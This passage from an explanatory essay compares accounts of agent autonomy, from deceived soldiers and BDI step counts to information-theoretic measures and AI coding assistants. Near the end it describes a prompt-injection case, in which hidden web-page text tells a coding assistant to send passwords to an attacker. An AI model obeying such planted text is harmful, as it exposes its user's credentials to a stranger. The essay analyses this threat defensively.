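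On the other side, the entry also describes a sense in which a man hasn't authorised what he is doing if he doesn't realise that it amounts to something he wants to avoid. The soldier authorised himself to cross by the only bridge left, not to walk into an ambush. But the same is true if an honest scout sends him into an ambush by mistake, so this can't explain what is special about deception.

These arguments are all about self-government, but Othello can govern himself without being autonomous from Iago in how he treats Desdemona. Likewise, the soldier makes his own decision about the bridge, but he isn't autonomous from the enemy in making it.

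Recording deception separately from orders still has a practical use. An army that wants its soldiers to make more of their own decisions can issue fewer orders, but that won't stop planted reports from misleading them, so it also needs better ways of checking what they hear.

### Counting the steps from outside to inside

In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), Huber scores a software agent's autonomy separately in four respects. Three give BDI its name: beliefs about the world, desires (the agent's goals) and intentions (plans it has committed itself to). The fourth is capabilities, such as the library of plans the agent knows how to carry out. Each score is the number of steps between outside influences and what the agent stores. A step can be reasoning, which gives the agent a chance to reject what it has received, or a new representation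 of the information, which Huber regards as less "contaminated" by the outside than the one before.

A soldier who marks his map with whatever he hears has one step between the report and his beliefs. Another soldier writes each report on a list, then checks the list against a second source before marking his map. He has three steps: the writing, the list and the checking. Each added pair of a procedure and the representation it produces adds two steps, so k added pairs give a score of 2k + 1.

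Huber counts the steps along every route by which outside influence can reach an agent, and takes the smallest number as the agent's score. If the careful soldier immediately believes anything on headquarters notepaper, his score is min(3, 1) = 1, and an enemy could influence him by stealing some notepaper. Outsiders would have complete control over an agent with a score of 0. Nothing outside could ever affect an agent with an infinite score, which Huber thinks would probably make it "completely sociopathic".

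Huber applies the measure to JAM, an agent architecture he developed. JAM scores 3 for intentions and 1 each for beliefs, goals and capabilities. The low scores come from an optional procedure called the Observer, which can use messages and perceptions to change the agent's beliefs or give it new goals. Disabling the Observer would raise all three low scores to at least 3, but agents typically can't run well for long without it. Similarly, a soldier who refused to listen to anyone to protect himself from lies would struggle to do his job.

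These scores identify gullible agents, which Barber and Martin's measure doesn't. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to how well those steps work. A soldier who copied each report into five notebooks without questioning it would score high, and Huber accepts that beyond some point extra layers would bring no real benefit. The scores also don't depend on what any particular agent has done. A gullible soldier scores 1 for beliefs even if everyone he meets is honest, and a careful one still scores 3 after an enemy has fooled him. Huber's measure describes how exposed an agent is to influence, whereas A(X, Y, g) concerns the influence of one named agent.

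The score for capabilities covers a kind of influence that isn't in the river story. Suppose the enemy slips a forged page into the soldier's field manual, with an instruction to radio his position on a certain frequency before crossing any river. The page has no effect until he next has to cross one. Huber describes a similar danger for programs. A hostile plan in an agent's library may never run, because it has to match a goal or conclusion the agent already has. If it runs, it could take complete control and even make the agent another agent's "slave". The forged page is hard to place in Barber and Martin's scheme, because it gives the soldier a false belief about army procedure and adds a subtask to his crossing.

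### Whose goals the soldier pursues

Huber objects that on Luck and d'Inverno's account, an agent would still count as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. In 1995, Castelfranchi addressed the source of an agent's goals by distinguishing executive autonomy (freedom over means) from motivational autonomy (having ends of one's own). In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), he contrasts a system guided by its own motives with one that merely executes orders and can adapt only the timing and the means.

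A sapper whose commander orders him to cross a river by nightfall, but lets him decide how, has executive but not motivational autonomy. A deserter who is going home to his family and follows a smuggler's instructions at every turn has motivational but not executive autonomy. Castelfranchi would presumably call the deserter more autonomous in the deepest sense. By Barber and Martin's measure, the sapper is more autonomous with respect to the goal of crossing, because nobody intervenes in how he pursues it.

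The short definition says that the sapper isn't autonomous from his commander and that the deserter isn't autonomous from the smuggler. It can also say what the difference is, if we split the relation in two:

- A-end(X, Y, g): Y gives X no input about whether to pursue g.
- A-means(X, Y, g): Y gives X no input about how to pursue g.

A(X, Y, g) holds when A-means and A-end both hold. Only A-means holds for the sapper and his commander, and only A-end holds for the deserter and the smuggler.

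Even a soldier who obeys an order acts on a motive of his own, such as loyalty. Castelfranchi's slides contrast such goals, which an agent chooses to adopt, with goals that somebody writes into a system without giving it any real choice.

The deceived soldier doesn't adopt the enemy's goal. He doesn't know that the enemy wants him at the north bridge, and he would stay away if he did. Like Luck and d'Inverno's table, he serves a goal without pursuing it. Castelfranchi says we can rely on someone else to achieve our goal either by exploiting what he does autonomously or by influencing him to adopt the goal. The enemy does something in between, because he exploits the soldier's existing goal of crossing but changes the soldier's beliefs so that pursuing it leads to the ambush. A-end holds between the soldier and the enemy, but A-means doesn't. If we asked only whose goals the soldier was pursuing,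 we would answer that they were his own and miss the deception.

Castelfranchi offers some protection against this. According to Huber's summary, his "double filter" requires an agent to reason about outside information before accepting it, and lets outside influences change its goals only through its beliefs. Others could therefore change the goals of an agent that believed everything. The 2012 commentary adds "autonomy in believing", which includes having independent sources of information and being able to resist wrong information. A soldier who can see the south bridge through binoculars has some of this autonomy and can discover the lie.

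### Advice he asked for

Suppose the soldier asks the scout which bridge she would use. She says the north one, and he goes there. It seems harsh to say that asking a sensible question made him less autonomous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry argues that to form an intention, an agent has to treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice or command. This could be used to defend the view that a soldier who asks for advice is still autonomous. But the same defence would apply to a soldier who obeys an order, since he too judges that he should do as he is told. If this were enough to make someone autonomous from another agent, everyone who acted deliberately would be.

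How the soldier uses the scout's recommendation matters more than whether he asked for it. He may treat it as evidence about the bridges, because she has seen them. Then, like her report, it is input only as far as her own wishes shape it. But if he decided beforehand to take whichever bridge she named, she decides which bridge he takes, just as his commander would.

Barber and Martin's account allows for this arrangement. They describe agents that can change, while they are operating, who makes the decisions for a particular goal and who has to carry them out. A soldier who lets the scout choose the bridge becomes less autonomous in that choice, even though letting her choose was his idea. He may still be autonomous from her in wanting to cross and in deciding whom to ask.

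People who defer to an adviser usually do so within limits. The soldier may be willing to take whichever bridge the scout recommends, but not to swim. Huber similarly distinguishes between agents that blindly accept other agents' plans and agents that first check those plans for forbidden actions, such as erasing the computer's hard drive. The fewer recommendations the soldier would reject, the more of the decision he has left to the scout.

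Asking the scout a question doesn't preserve the soldier's autonomy if her answer is dishonest. If she is an enemy in disguise and chooses her answer to send him into the ambush, he is no more autonomous from her than if he had found a forged report on the road.

### Drawing a boundary around the soldier

*What is autonomy?* takes a different approach, starting from the line between an agent and everything else. It defines an agent as autonomous when its outsides don't control its insides. Lakin's main example is a bacterium, whose membrane affects what comes in and goes out. The bacterium stays autonomous only as long as the membrane doesn't dissolve. Lakin treats complete autonomy as a limit that nothing can reach.

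We can apply this definition to deception without deciding whether the lie was a kind of order or whether the enemy took part in the soldier's decision. The soldier's beliefs are inside him, the enemy is outside, and the enemy controls what he believes about the south bridge.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a mathematical account of such boundaries. It divides the complete state of the world at each time t into four parts:

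- V, the *viscera*, or inside, such as the soldier's thoughts.
- A, the *active boundary*, which the inside mainly controls, such as his speech and movements.
- P, the *passive boundary*, which the outside mainly controls, such as what reaches his eyes and ears.
- E, the *environment*, which is everything else, including the scout and the enemy.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two others, so that once we know the blanket, neither side tells us anything more about the other. Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because P carries influence inwards and A carries it outwards, and approximate because some influence gets past it. Critch calls inward leakage *infiltration* and defines it as

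Infil = Agg over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another when we already know a third. "Agg" combines the results for different times, for example by averaging them. Imagine an observer who knows everything about the soldier's current thoughts, movements and sensations. Infiltration is how much better she could predict his next thoughts and movements if she also knew the state of the world outside him. If it is zero, the outside affects him only through P.

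Suppose the enemy tosses a fair coin to decide which of two bridges to ambush, and has hidden a device in the soldier's brain that turns him towards that bridge without his feeling anything. An observer who knows only the soldier's own state and sensations can't tell which way he will turn, so she has one bit of uncertainty. Learning how the coin landed removes that uncertainty, so the infiltration at that step is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

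Now suppose the enemy has no device and uses the coin to decide which bridge to report as collapsed. The coin determines the soldier's route as completely as before. But an observer who knows what he has heard can already predict his route, so learning how the coin landed doesn't improve her prediction, and the infiltration is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

The formal condition therefore detects the device but not the lie. It also supports the view that the deceived soldier decides for himself. Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes only V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only when there is no infiltration, and the lie causes none. Unlike Lakin's informal definition, the formal condition misses deception, which leaves it close to Barber and Martin's position.

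Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) explains Critch's model in plainer terms, saying that people want to take in information and then decide what to do with it. A person who believes a lie still does both. One commenter objects that knowing an attacker can hijack you only through the expected channel isn't much help.

In a later passage, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch says that an AI system must leave people able to decide independently whether to correct it. The system would violate a person's boundary if it interfered with her perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminished her autonomy to make that decision. This covers lies, even though they arrive through the senses. But an honest scout also changes what the soldier perceives, and by this standard the change is a violation only if it diminishes the soldier's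 autonomy. Using the same standard to define autonomy would therefore be circular.

The boundary approach is more helpful about requested advice. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If each opens its boundary by following its own decision rule, the DNA crosses the boundaries without violating them. A soldier who asks for directions is in a similar position. That explains why the scout doesn't wrong him by answering, although he may still have let her choose the bridge.

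A drawback of this approach is that the environment includes everything outside the soldier, agent or not. Lakin counts viruses in the air as a source of leakage, so a soldier whose fever clouds his judgement has lost some autonomy, although nobody is directing him. Splitting E into the enemy and everything else, and measuring the infiltration from each, wouldn't identify direction that comes through the senses. Suppose fog hides the south bridge one morning and the soldier, thinking the bridge has gone, walks north. The next morning, the enemy hides it with smoke that looks just like the fog, and he walks north again. His environment controls his beliefs equally on both days, and infiltration is zero on both. The short definition counts only the smoke as input, because the enemy would have put it over the north bridge if the ambush had been at the south one.

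## A simple automaton and its surroundings: measuring autonomy from something that is not an agent

Some researchers would say that the fog reduces the soldier's autonomy as much as the smoke does. If autonomy means freedom from outside control, it shouldn't matter whether the control comes from an agent. These researchers let the second party be the environment, and some of them have worked out how to measure a system's autonomy from it.

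### Autonomy from stimuli

Castelfranchi called autonomy from the environment "stimulus-autonomy" and connected it with the problem of the external causes of behaviour, which he named the "Descartes problem". If events around an agent cause everything it does, it is hard to see in what sense the agent acts. He answered that an agent can react cognitively, so that its response to a stimulus depends on its own mental architecture.

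A patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee, whatever she believes or wants. But when her doorbell rings, she gets up if she expects a parcel and stays in her chair if she expects a salesman. The bell affects what she does, but only together with her beliefs and goals.

Stimulus-autonomy therefore doesn't require an agent to ignore its surroundings. But it can't replace autonomy from other agents. A soldier who obeys every order still acts through his beliefs and goals, so he has a lot of stimulus-autonomy but very little autonomy from his commander. The reverse is also possible, as when a hermit who has no commander can't control a nervous twitch.

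Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, treat autonomy from the environment as one of several kinds. They classify the forms of autonomy in the literature using the "Vowels" approach, which describes a multi-agent system by its Agents, Environment, Interactions and Organisation, and sometimes its Users. An agent can then be autonomous from its surroundings but not from its user, or from its user but not from an organisation's norms. Their general definition, which Nowostawski and Purvis criticise for the word "imposed", doesn't require Y, whatever the agent is autonomous from, to be an agent itself. Under this definition, a storm can impose a landing on a pilot just as an air traffic controller can.

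### A measure in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made a tentative proposal for measuring autonomy from an environment. They start by dividing the world into a system, whose state at time n is Sₙ, and an environment, whose state is Eₙ. The measure uses three quantities from information theory:

- *Entropy*, H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), is the uncertainty about S, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.
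- *Conditional entropy*, H(S | E), is the average uncertainty about S that remains once we know E.
- *Mutual information*, I(R; S) = H(R) − H(R | S), is how much knowing S reduces our uncertainty about R.

A system's autonomy is the mutual information between its current state and its next one, conditional on the environment's history. Writing E for that history up to time n, this is

A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | E) = H(Sₙ₊₁ | E) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, E).

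The first term is large if the system's next state is uncertain given the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this non-heteronomy, and explains it as the environment's history not determining the agent. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that remains when we also know the system's current state. The score is therefore high only if the environment leaves much uncertainty about the next state and knowing the system's current state removes much of it.

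Three systems with two states each, 0 and 1, show how the measure works:

- The *keeper* stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, whatever the environment does. Both states are equally likely overall.
- The *copier* takes on the value of a random bit in the environment.
- The *clock* alternates between 0 and 1. It started in a random state, and nothing in the environment carries any information about which.

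| | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the system's state too | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The keeper's remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. More generally, a system that ignores its environment and keeps its state with probability p, with both states equally likely, scores

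1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At p = ½ each step is a coin toss and the system scores 0, so being unpredictable doesn't count as being autonomous on this measure. At p = 0 the system is the clock, which scores 1 bit. At p = 1 it never changes, like a stone that landed on one of its two sides at random, and it also scores 1 bit.

The clock's score depends on its random start. If we know that it began at 0 and how many steps it has taken, its current state has no uncertainty left to remove, so it scores 0. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, reduce this problem by using the fraction of time a system spends in each state over a long run. The clock then scores 1 bit whichever state it started in. But in one of their experiments, choosing the starting states at random still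 changed the scores considerably.

### When the system affects its environment

The measure assumes that influence runs only from the environment to the system. Suppose the clock controls a lamp, which is its whole environment. At each step, the lamp takes on the clock's previous state, so the two are always in opposite states. Anyone who can see the lamp can predict the clock's next state, so the clock's measured autonomy falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the clock runs exactly as before and has only gained control of the lamp.

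For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and using a simpler measure,

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ).

This restores the clock's score to 1 bit. But A* gives the wrong result for a copier that takes its state from a lamp that alternates by itself. The copier's current state perfectly predicts its next one, so the copier scores 1 bit even though it only copies the lamp.

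The clock with its lamp and the copier with its lamp produce the same record. In both cases the system and the lamp are always in opposite states, and both switch at every step. No calculation from the record alone can tell which is in control. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, explain the two measures as different ways of sharing out the same information:

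A* + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) = A + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ).

For both pairs, the equation becomes 1 + 0 = 0 + 1. A* attributes everything that either the system or the environment could explain to the system, while A attributes it to the environment.

Bertschinger and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a causal version of their measure, which requires knowing how the system and the environment interact. For example, if an experimenter switches the lamp, the copier follows it but the clock doesn't.

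Even then, one problem remains. Suppose a commander shouts at random half the time, and a soldier turns to face the opposite way whenever she does. Someone who has heard every shout but doesn't know which way he faced at the start has 1 bit of uncertainty about which way he will face next. Knowing which way he is facing now removes that uncertainty. The soldier's autonomy from the shouts is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the same as the clock's, although he turns only when his commander makes him.

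Krakauer and colleagues call such cases synergistic, because neither the system nor the environment alone predicts much about what happens next. Ingel and colleagues split A into the information that only the system's state provides and the information that comes from combining that state with the environment's. They suggest that the first part may be the better measure of autonomy, and it is correctly zero for the soldier.

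### What the scores leave out

The clock has the highest score a two-state system can have, but it pursues no goal. If someone stops it for a moment, it doesn't make up the lost time, and it would keep alternating whatever the consequences. The clock and the stone, which scores just as high, would both fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency, as the ordinary thermostat does.

*Hybrid Life* (2022) nonetheless describes proposals on which a system has more agency the better its state predicts its own future. On these proposals, the clock and the stone would be more agent-like than the keeper, because the keeper sometimes does something unexpected.

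Krakauer and colleagues want to use such measures to find where individuals begin and end, without assuming that organisms are the right units. Their procedure extends a system's boundary as long as this improves how well the system predicts its own future. They also prove that enlarging a system never lowers either autonomy score. If a clock in Lisbon and another in Oslo are started independently at random, the pair scores 2 bits when treated as one system, twice as much as either clock alone. A larger score is therefore poor evidence that the parts belong together.

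Besides prediction, Krakauer and colleagues require an individual to have some robustness, such as mechanisms that monitor its internal states and keep deviations small. They say that this self-preserving quality helps to distinguish biological systems from merely physical ones. This requirement would exclude the clock by adding something much like Covrigaru and Lindsay's homeostatic goals, so it supports the view that the first party has to pursue something.

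In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) build a similar condition into their measure, which counts only the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing. The test is to scramble the system's connection to its environment and see whether it still survives. A bacterium that couldn't tell where the sugar was would be more likely to starve, so its information about the sugar counts. The clock has no information about its surroundings to scramble. But their measure reflects how well a system uses its environment, which is nearly the opposite of independence from it.

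The scores also leave out whether the input comes from an agent, as the copier shows. It scores 0 if its random bit records whether it is raining, and also if the bit is an order from a commander who tosses a coin, because the formula contains only probabilities and these are the same in both cases. A commander with a plan would usually produce a different pattern of bits from the weather, but the copier would still score 0, since its next state would still depend only on the bit.

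Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the proposal that it raised the question of how to attribute control, which they described as responsibility for observed effects. Their causal measure partly answers this question, because it can show that the copier's state comes from outside, but not whether anyone outside is trying to bring that state about.

### Evolved networks and trained agents

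In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) tested the measure on small neural networks evolved in a computer simulation. Each network steered an agent along a winding path, with symbols at the bends showing which way to turn. In the easiest condition, each symbol kept the same meaning. In the other two, the meanings changed at random between trials, so the agent had to work out which symbol meant left and remember it.

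She ran 50 separate evolutions in each condition, took one agent from the last generation of each evolution, and analysed the 97 agents that completed every path. She used the last four states of each agent's sensors as the environment's history.

| Turn symbols | Agents completing every path | Autonomy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | about 0 |
| Two, with changing meanings | 31 of 50 | about 1 |
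| Four, with changing meanings | 16 of 50 | about 1 |

The scores hardly varied within each condition, although the networks were wired quite differently. They reflected what the task required, and Albantakis could learn little from them about how a particular network met that requirement. She thinks the extra bit in the second condition is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean. She might have expected a higher score with four symbols, but none of the successful agents used both of the sensors needed to distinguish all four.

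The agent got this memory from its environment. She notes that the score might therefore fall to zero if the calculation went back far enough to include when the agent learned the meanings. Bertschinger also found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in a 2009 research report.

The same thing can happen with orders. Suppose a commander tells a soldier at dawn either to go left at green flares and right at red ones, or the reverse. She says nothing more that day, and he follows the flares. Someone who knows only the last hour's flares can't predict his turns, so the soldier scores 1 bit. If the history includes the dawn order, he scores 0. Under the short definition, he isn't autonomous from the commander in choosing his turns, however long ago she gave the order.

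Albantakis rightly argues against discounting all memory for this reason, because memory makes a system less dependent on its immediate surroundings. A woman who learned to read from a teacher forty years ago still uses what he taught her, but he does not decide which books she reads.

Albantakis also calculated a causal version of the measure, based on how the networks would behave if all states of their sensors were equally likely. These scores did vary within each condition, and their correlation with the ordinary scores was 0.70. Another causal measure, of how much a network's hidden units contributed to its movements, didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. She concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy.

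The short definition gives less weight to how an agent is wired internally. On the variation reading, two agents that would respond identically to everything Y might offer are equally autonomous from Y, even if only one of them has internal connections that form loops.

Ingel and colleagues tracked the autonomy scores of two kinds of agent as they learned from rewards. One kind moved around a grid of 25 squares, looking for food that appeared in the corners and could disappear before the agent arrived. The researchers defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for. Its scores fell late in training. The researchers suggest this is because the best behaviour leaves fewer options open. When the food rarely disappeared, the best policy was always to go after it, and the information that came only from the agent's own state dropped to zero.

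This is the bacterium's problem again, now with numbers: the better the agent pursued its food, the less autonomous it became from its surroundings.

The other kind of agent earned rewards by reproducing a repeating pattern of three symbols, which the researchers hid from it some of the time. They varied the probability of hiding the pattern from 0 to 1 and trained 30 agents at each of 11 settings. When the pattern was hidden more often, the agents relied more on memory, and autonomy made up a larger share of the information that predicted their next state. The researchers also gave the agents wrong symbols about a fifth of the time when the pattern was visible. Among agents that had trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those whose states carried more information of their own tended to cope better with these errors.

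### Whether independence needs another name

The last result is good evidence that the scores measure something real. An engineer building a robot for smoke-filled buildings would want to know how well it can work when its cameras fail, whether or not a person started the fire. So one way to settle the disagreement is to keep the property but call it something else, such as independence from the environment.

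The objection to renaming it is that researchers already call it autonomy and have as much right to the word as anyone. Castelfranchi's approach suggests a compromise in which autonomy is the general relation, and stimulus-autonomy and social autonomy are two kinds of it. This works well enough as terminology. Saying that a robot is autonomous from its stimuli is unlikely to mislead anyone, whereas calling it simply "autonomous" could suggest that nobody tells it what to do.

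But the two kinds of autonomy have less in common than their shared name suggests, because neither can be substituted for the other. The patient whose knee jerks in an empty room lacks stimulus-autonomy, but no agent is directing her. The obedient soldier has stimulus-autonomy, yet he acts under another agent's direction. The soldier who turns round at every shout shows that letting E stand for a commander's orders isn't enough to turn the measure into a test of social autonomy.

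Another quantity from the same theory comes closer to what the short definition needs. It is the information that flows from the environment into the system,

I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ),

which is how much the environment's state adds to what the system's own state already tells us about what it will do next. Let E be the commander's latest order. The flow is 1 bit for a soldier who copies random orders and 1 bit for the soldier who turns round at every shout. It is 0 for the clock and the keeper. These are the right answers if the flow is supposed to measure input.

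The measure still fails when the orders are predictable. A soldier on parade who obeys a regular sequence of "left, right, left, right" shows no flow, because we can predict his next step from his last. Krakauer and colleagues accept that a system can be closed in this sense without being causally independent, as long as it can predict the influences on it. To find out whether the soldier is following the orders or merely marching in time with them, the commander would have to apply the variation reading and call "left" twice in a row.

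The same experiment works on a weathervane, which turns if we change the wind. The experiment shows whether X follows a signal from Y, but not whether Y is directing X. To test that, we have to change how X responds and see whether Y adjusts. The biologist adjusted when her bacterium swam away from sugar. The wind isn't directing the weathervane, because it will keep blowing from the same direction even if someone fits the arrow back to front.

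## An AI assistant, its user and its developer

Several parties could be directing an AI coding assistant, whereas nobody directs a weathervane. Suppose a bookseller asks an assistant to make the search page of her online shop faster, then goes to bed. For five hours it reads the shop's code, rewrites slow database queries, runs tests and repairs whatever it has broken. Its developer, the company that trained it, finished the training a year ago. Suppose too that the assistant passes whichever test for agency we prefer, so it can be X.

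As with the household, the assistant's electricity can't be Y because it isn't an agent. The company that supplies the electricity gives no input unless it uses its control of the supply to influence the assistant's work.

The bookseller chose the goal, so A-end fails between the assistant and her. Whether A-means holds depends on what else she says. If she says only "Make it faster," the assistant decides almost everything about how to do the work, but a ten-page specification could leave it little to decide.

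Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how users and Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

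These shares don't correspond exactly to ends and means, because Anthropic counts the choice of approach as planning. Anthropic also seems to weight every decision equally, although one choice of database may determine fifty later choices about code. Still, the shares suggest that users typically give a lot of input about what to pursue and much less about how to pursue it.

Now suppose the bookseller gives her request to a second AI system instead. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes such systems as orchestrators, which receive a broad objective and assign parts of it to specialised agents. The orchestrator tells the assistant to rewrite one query, so the assistant isn't autonomous from the orchestrator in taking on that subtask. The assistant receives nothing directly from the bookseller, so on the receipt reading it is autonomous from her. On the variation reading it isn't,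 because a different request from her would have led to a different subtask, just as a different order from the general would have changed what the private did.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks the chatbot to clarify, it doesn't become the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange.

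The essay distinguishes five levels by the user's role. Its hypothetical example is one agent with a fixed model, tools and working environment, which is asked at each level to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. *Operator*: the user plans and runs the research. The agent helps on demand, for example by summarising a report.
2. *Collaborator*: the user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
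3. *Consultant*: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. *Approver*: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential step.
5. *Observer*: the agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but has no other way to affect it.

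In mid-2025, the essay placed GitHub's and Replit's coding agents at the third level and the coding agent Devin at the fourth. The bookseller's assistant belongs at the fourth if its developer built it to ask before deleting data, even if it never has reason to ask while she is asleep.

The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency is therefore a matter of degree, but the short definition needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether X is an agent.

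Even a user who only observes the agent has made a request, which the short definition counts as input about what goal to pursue. At the highest level, the agent is therefore autonomous from her only in how it pursues the goal.

Passwords also count differently under the two accounts. An agent that needs passwords from its user falls short of the fifth level, because supplying them is involvement. Under the short definition, a password isn't input unless the bookseller grants or withholds it to steer the assistant. Like electricity, it is something she can supply without having any say in what the assistant does next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both kinds of involvement among the reasons Claude Code stops of its own accord. About 12% of these stops were to request missing credentials or access, and about 35% were to offer the user a choice between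 approaches.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a way to measure autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. Otherwise, the evaluator adds a user who only approves or rejects actions, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This procedure finds the least involvement the agent needs, so it returns to the need reading. An assistant that can finish the job alone reaches level five even if it would follow any suggestion from the bookseller, like the driver who knows the way but turns wherever her passenger says. The procedure also fits poorly with the essay's claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Of two agents with the same design, the one running on a weaker model may need more help to succeed and so receive a lower level.

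### Definitions from 2026

Newer definitions still focus mostly on how an agent does its work. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) assumes that an AI agent serves another party's objectives, and calls its operation autonomous if no human directly controls it at each step. By that standard, working toward the bookseller's goal doesn't make the assistant less autonomous.

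The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. Like the older definitions that Barber and Martin criticised, this one leaves out instructions from other programs, such as an orchestrator.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes five levels, each with a different form of control over an agent. At the third, people supervise the agent as it works. At the fifth, they set its policies and limits in advance and let it decide within them. The higher levels can therefore move human input earlier instead of removing it.

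The length of time an agent works alone is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic, which calls duration an imperfect proxy, reports that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. A user who writes a ten-page specification and stays silent for 45 minutes may have given more input than one who writes a single sentence and answers two questions.

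### Authority without input, and input without authority

On Ferreira's account, the bookseller's assistant is "delegated" rather than autonomous, however long it works alone, because the bookseller holds a mandate over it. The mandate records the goals and limits she has set, and she can revoke it.

Owning an agent or being able to shut it down isn't the same as holding a mandate over it. An agent can be autonomous while pursuing goals that someone else transferred to it, as long as that person kept no authority over its pursuit of them. By contrast, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even though people commonly call it autonomous.

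The same account applies to the orchestrator. Each agent in a chain of delegation can pass on all or part of its authority, but no more. If the bookseller forbids the orchestrator to delete customer records, the orchestrator can't authorise the assistant to delete them.

The bookseller has this authority all night, but she is asleep and gives no input. The assistant is therefore delegated on Ferreira's account, but under the short definition it is autonomous from the bookseller in how it rewrites the queries. If she were silently watching the screen, ready to step in as soon as the assistant touched the payment code, it would be less clear whether the assistant was autonomous from her. On the receipt reading, she would still be giving no input. On the variation reading, the assistant wouldn't be autonomous from her with respect to the payment code, because its decisions about that code would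 depend on what she was likely to say.

Real users seem to move from approving each action towards this kind of watching. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. A session without manual approvals may therefore still contain input from the user.

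Not every interruption is input, however. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of this resembles the honest scout's report, since a user may mention that the shop has two databases without caring what the assistant then decides. Users interrupted to change the requirements, which clearly is input, in only 5% of cases.

Approvals can also contribute less than they seem to. If the bookseller would click "yes" to anything, the assistant still has to wait for her, but her answers are unlikely to affect its choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises this rubber-stamping problem, but it classifies agents by their design, so her assistant stays at the fourth level whether or not she reads the requests.

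Input can also come from someone without authority. Suppose the assistant looks up a database manual online, and an attacker has hidden a sentence on the page telling coding assistants to send passwords to a certain address. Ferreira argues that text like this isn't an instruction, because its source has no authority over the agent. In Ferreira's view, a well-designed agent should treat it only as evidence, perhaps of a scam.

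If the assistant obeys the attacker anyway, the attacker still has no mandate, and the assistant remains the bookseller's delegate. Its level in the five-level scheme also stays the same, because the attacker isn't its user. But under the short definition, the assistant isn't autonomous from the attacker. This matters most at the fifth level, where an agent could act without its user's involvement while a stranger decides what it does.

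### Training as past input

The developer finished training the assistant a year ago and hasn't intervened since. Under the short definition, the goals the developer instilled still count as the assistant's own, but this leaves open whether the assistant is autonomous from its developer in having them.

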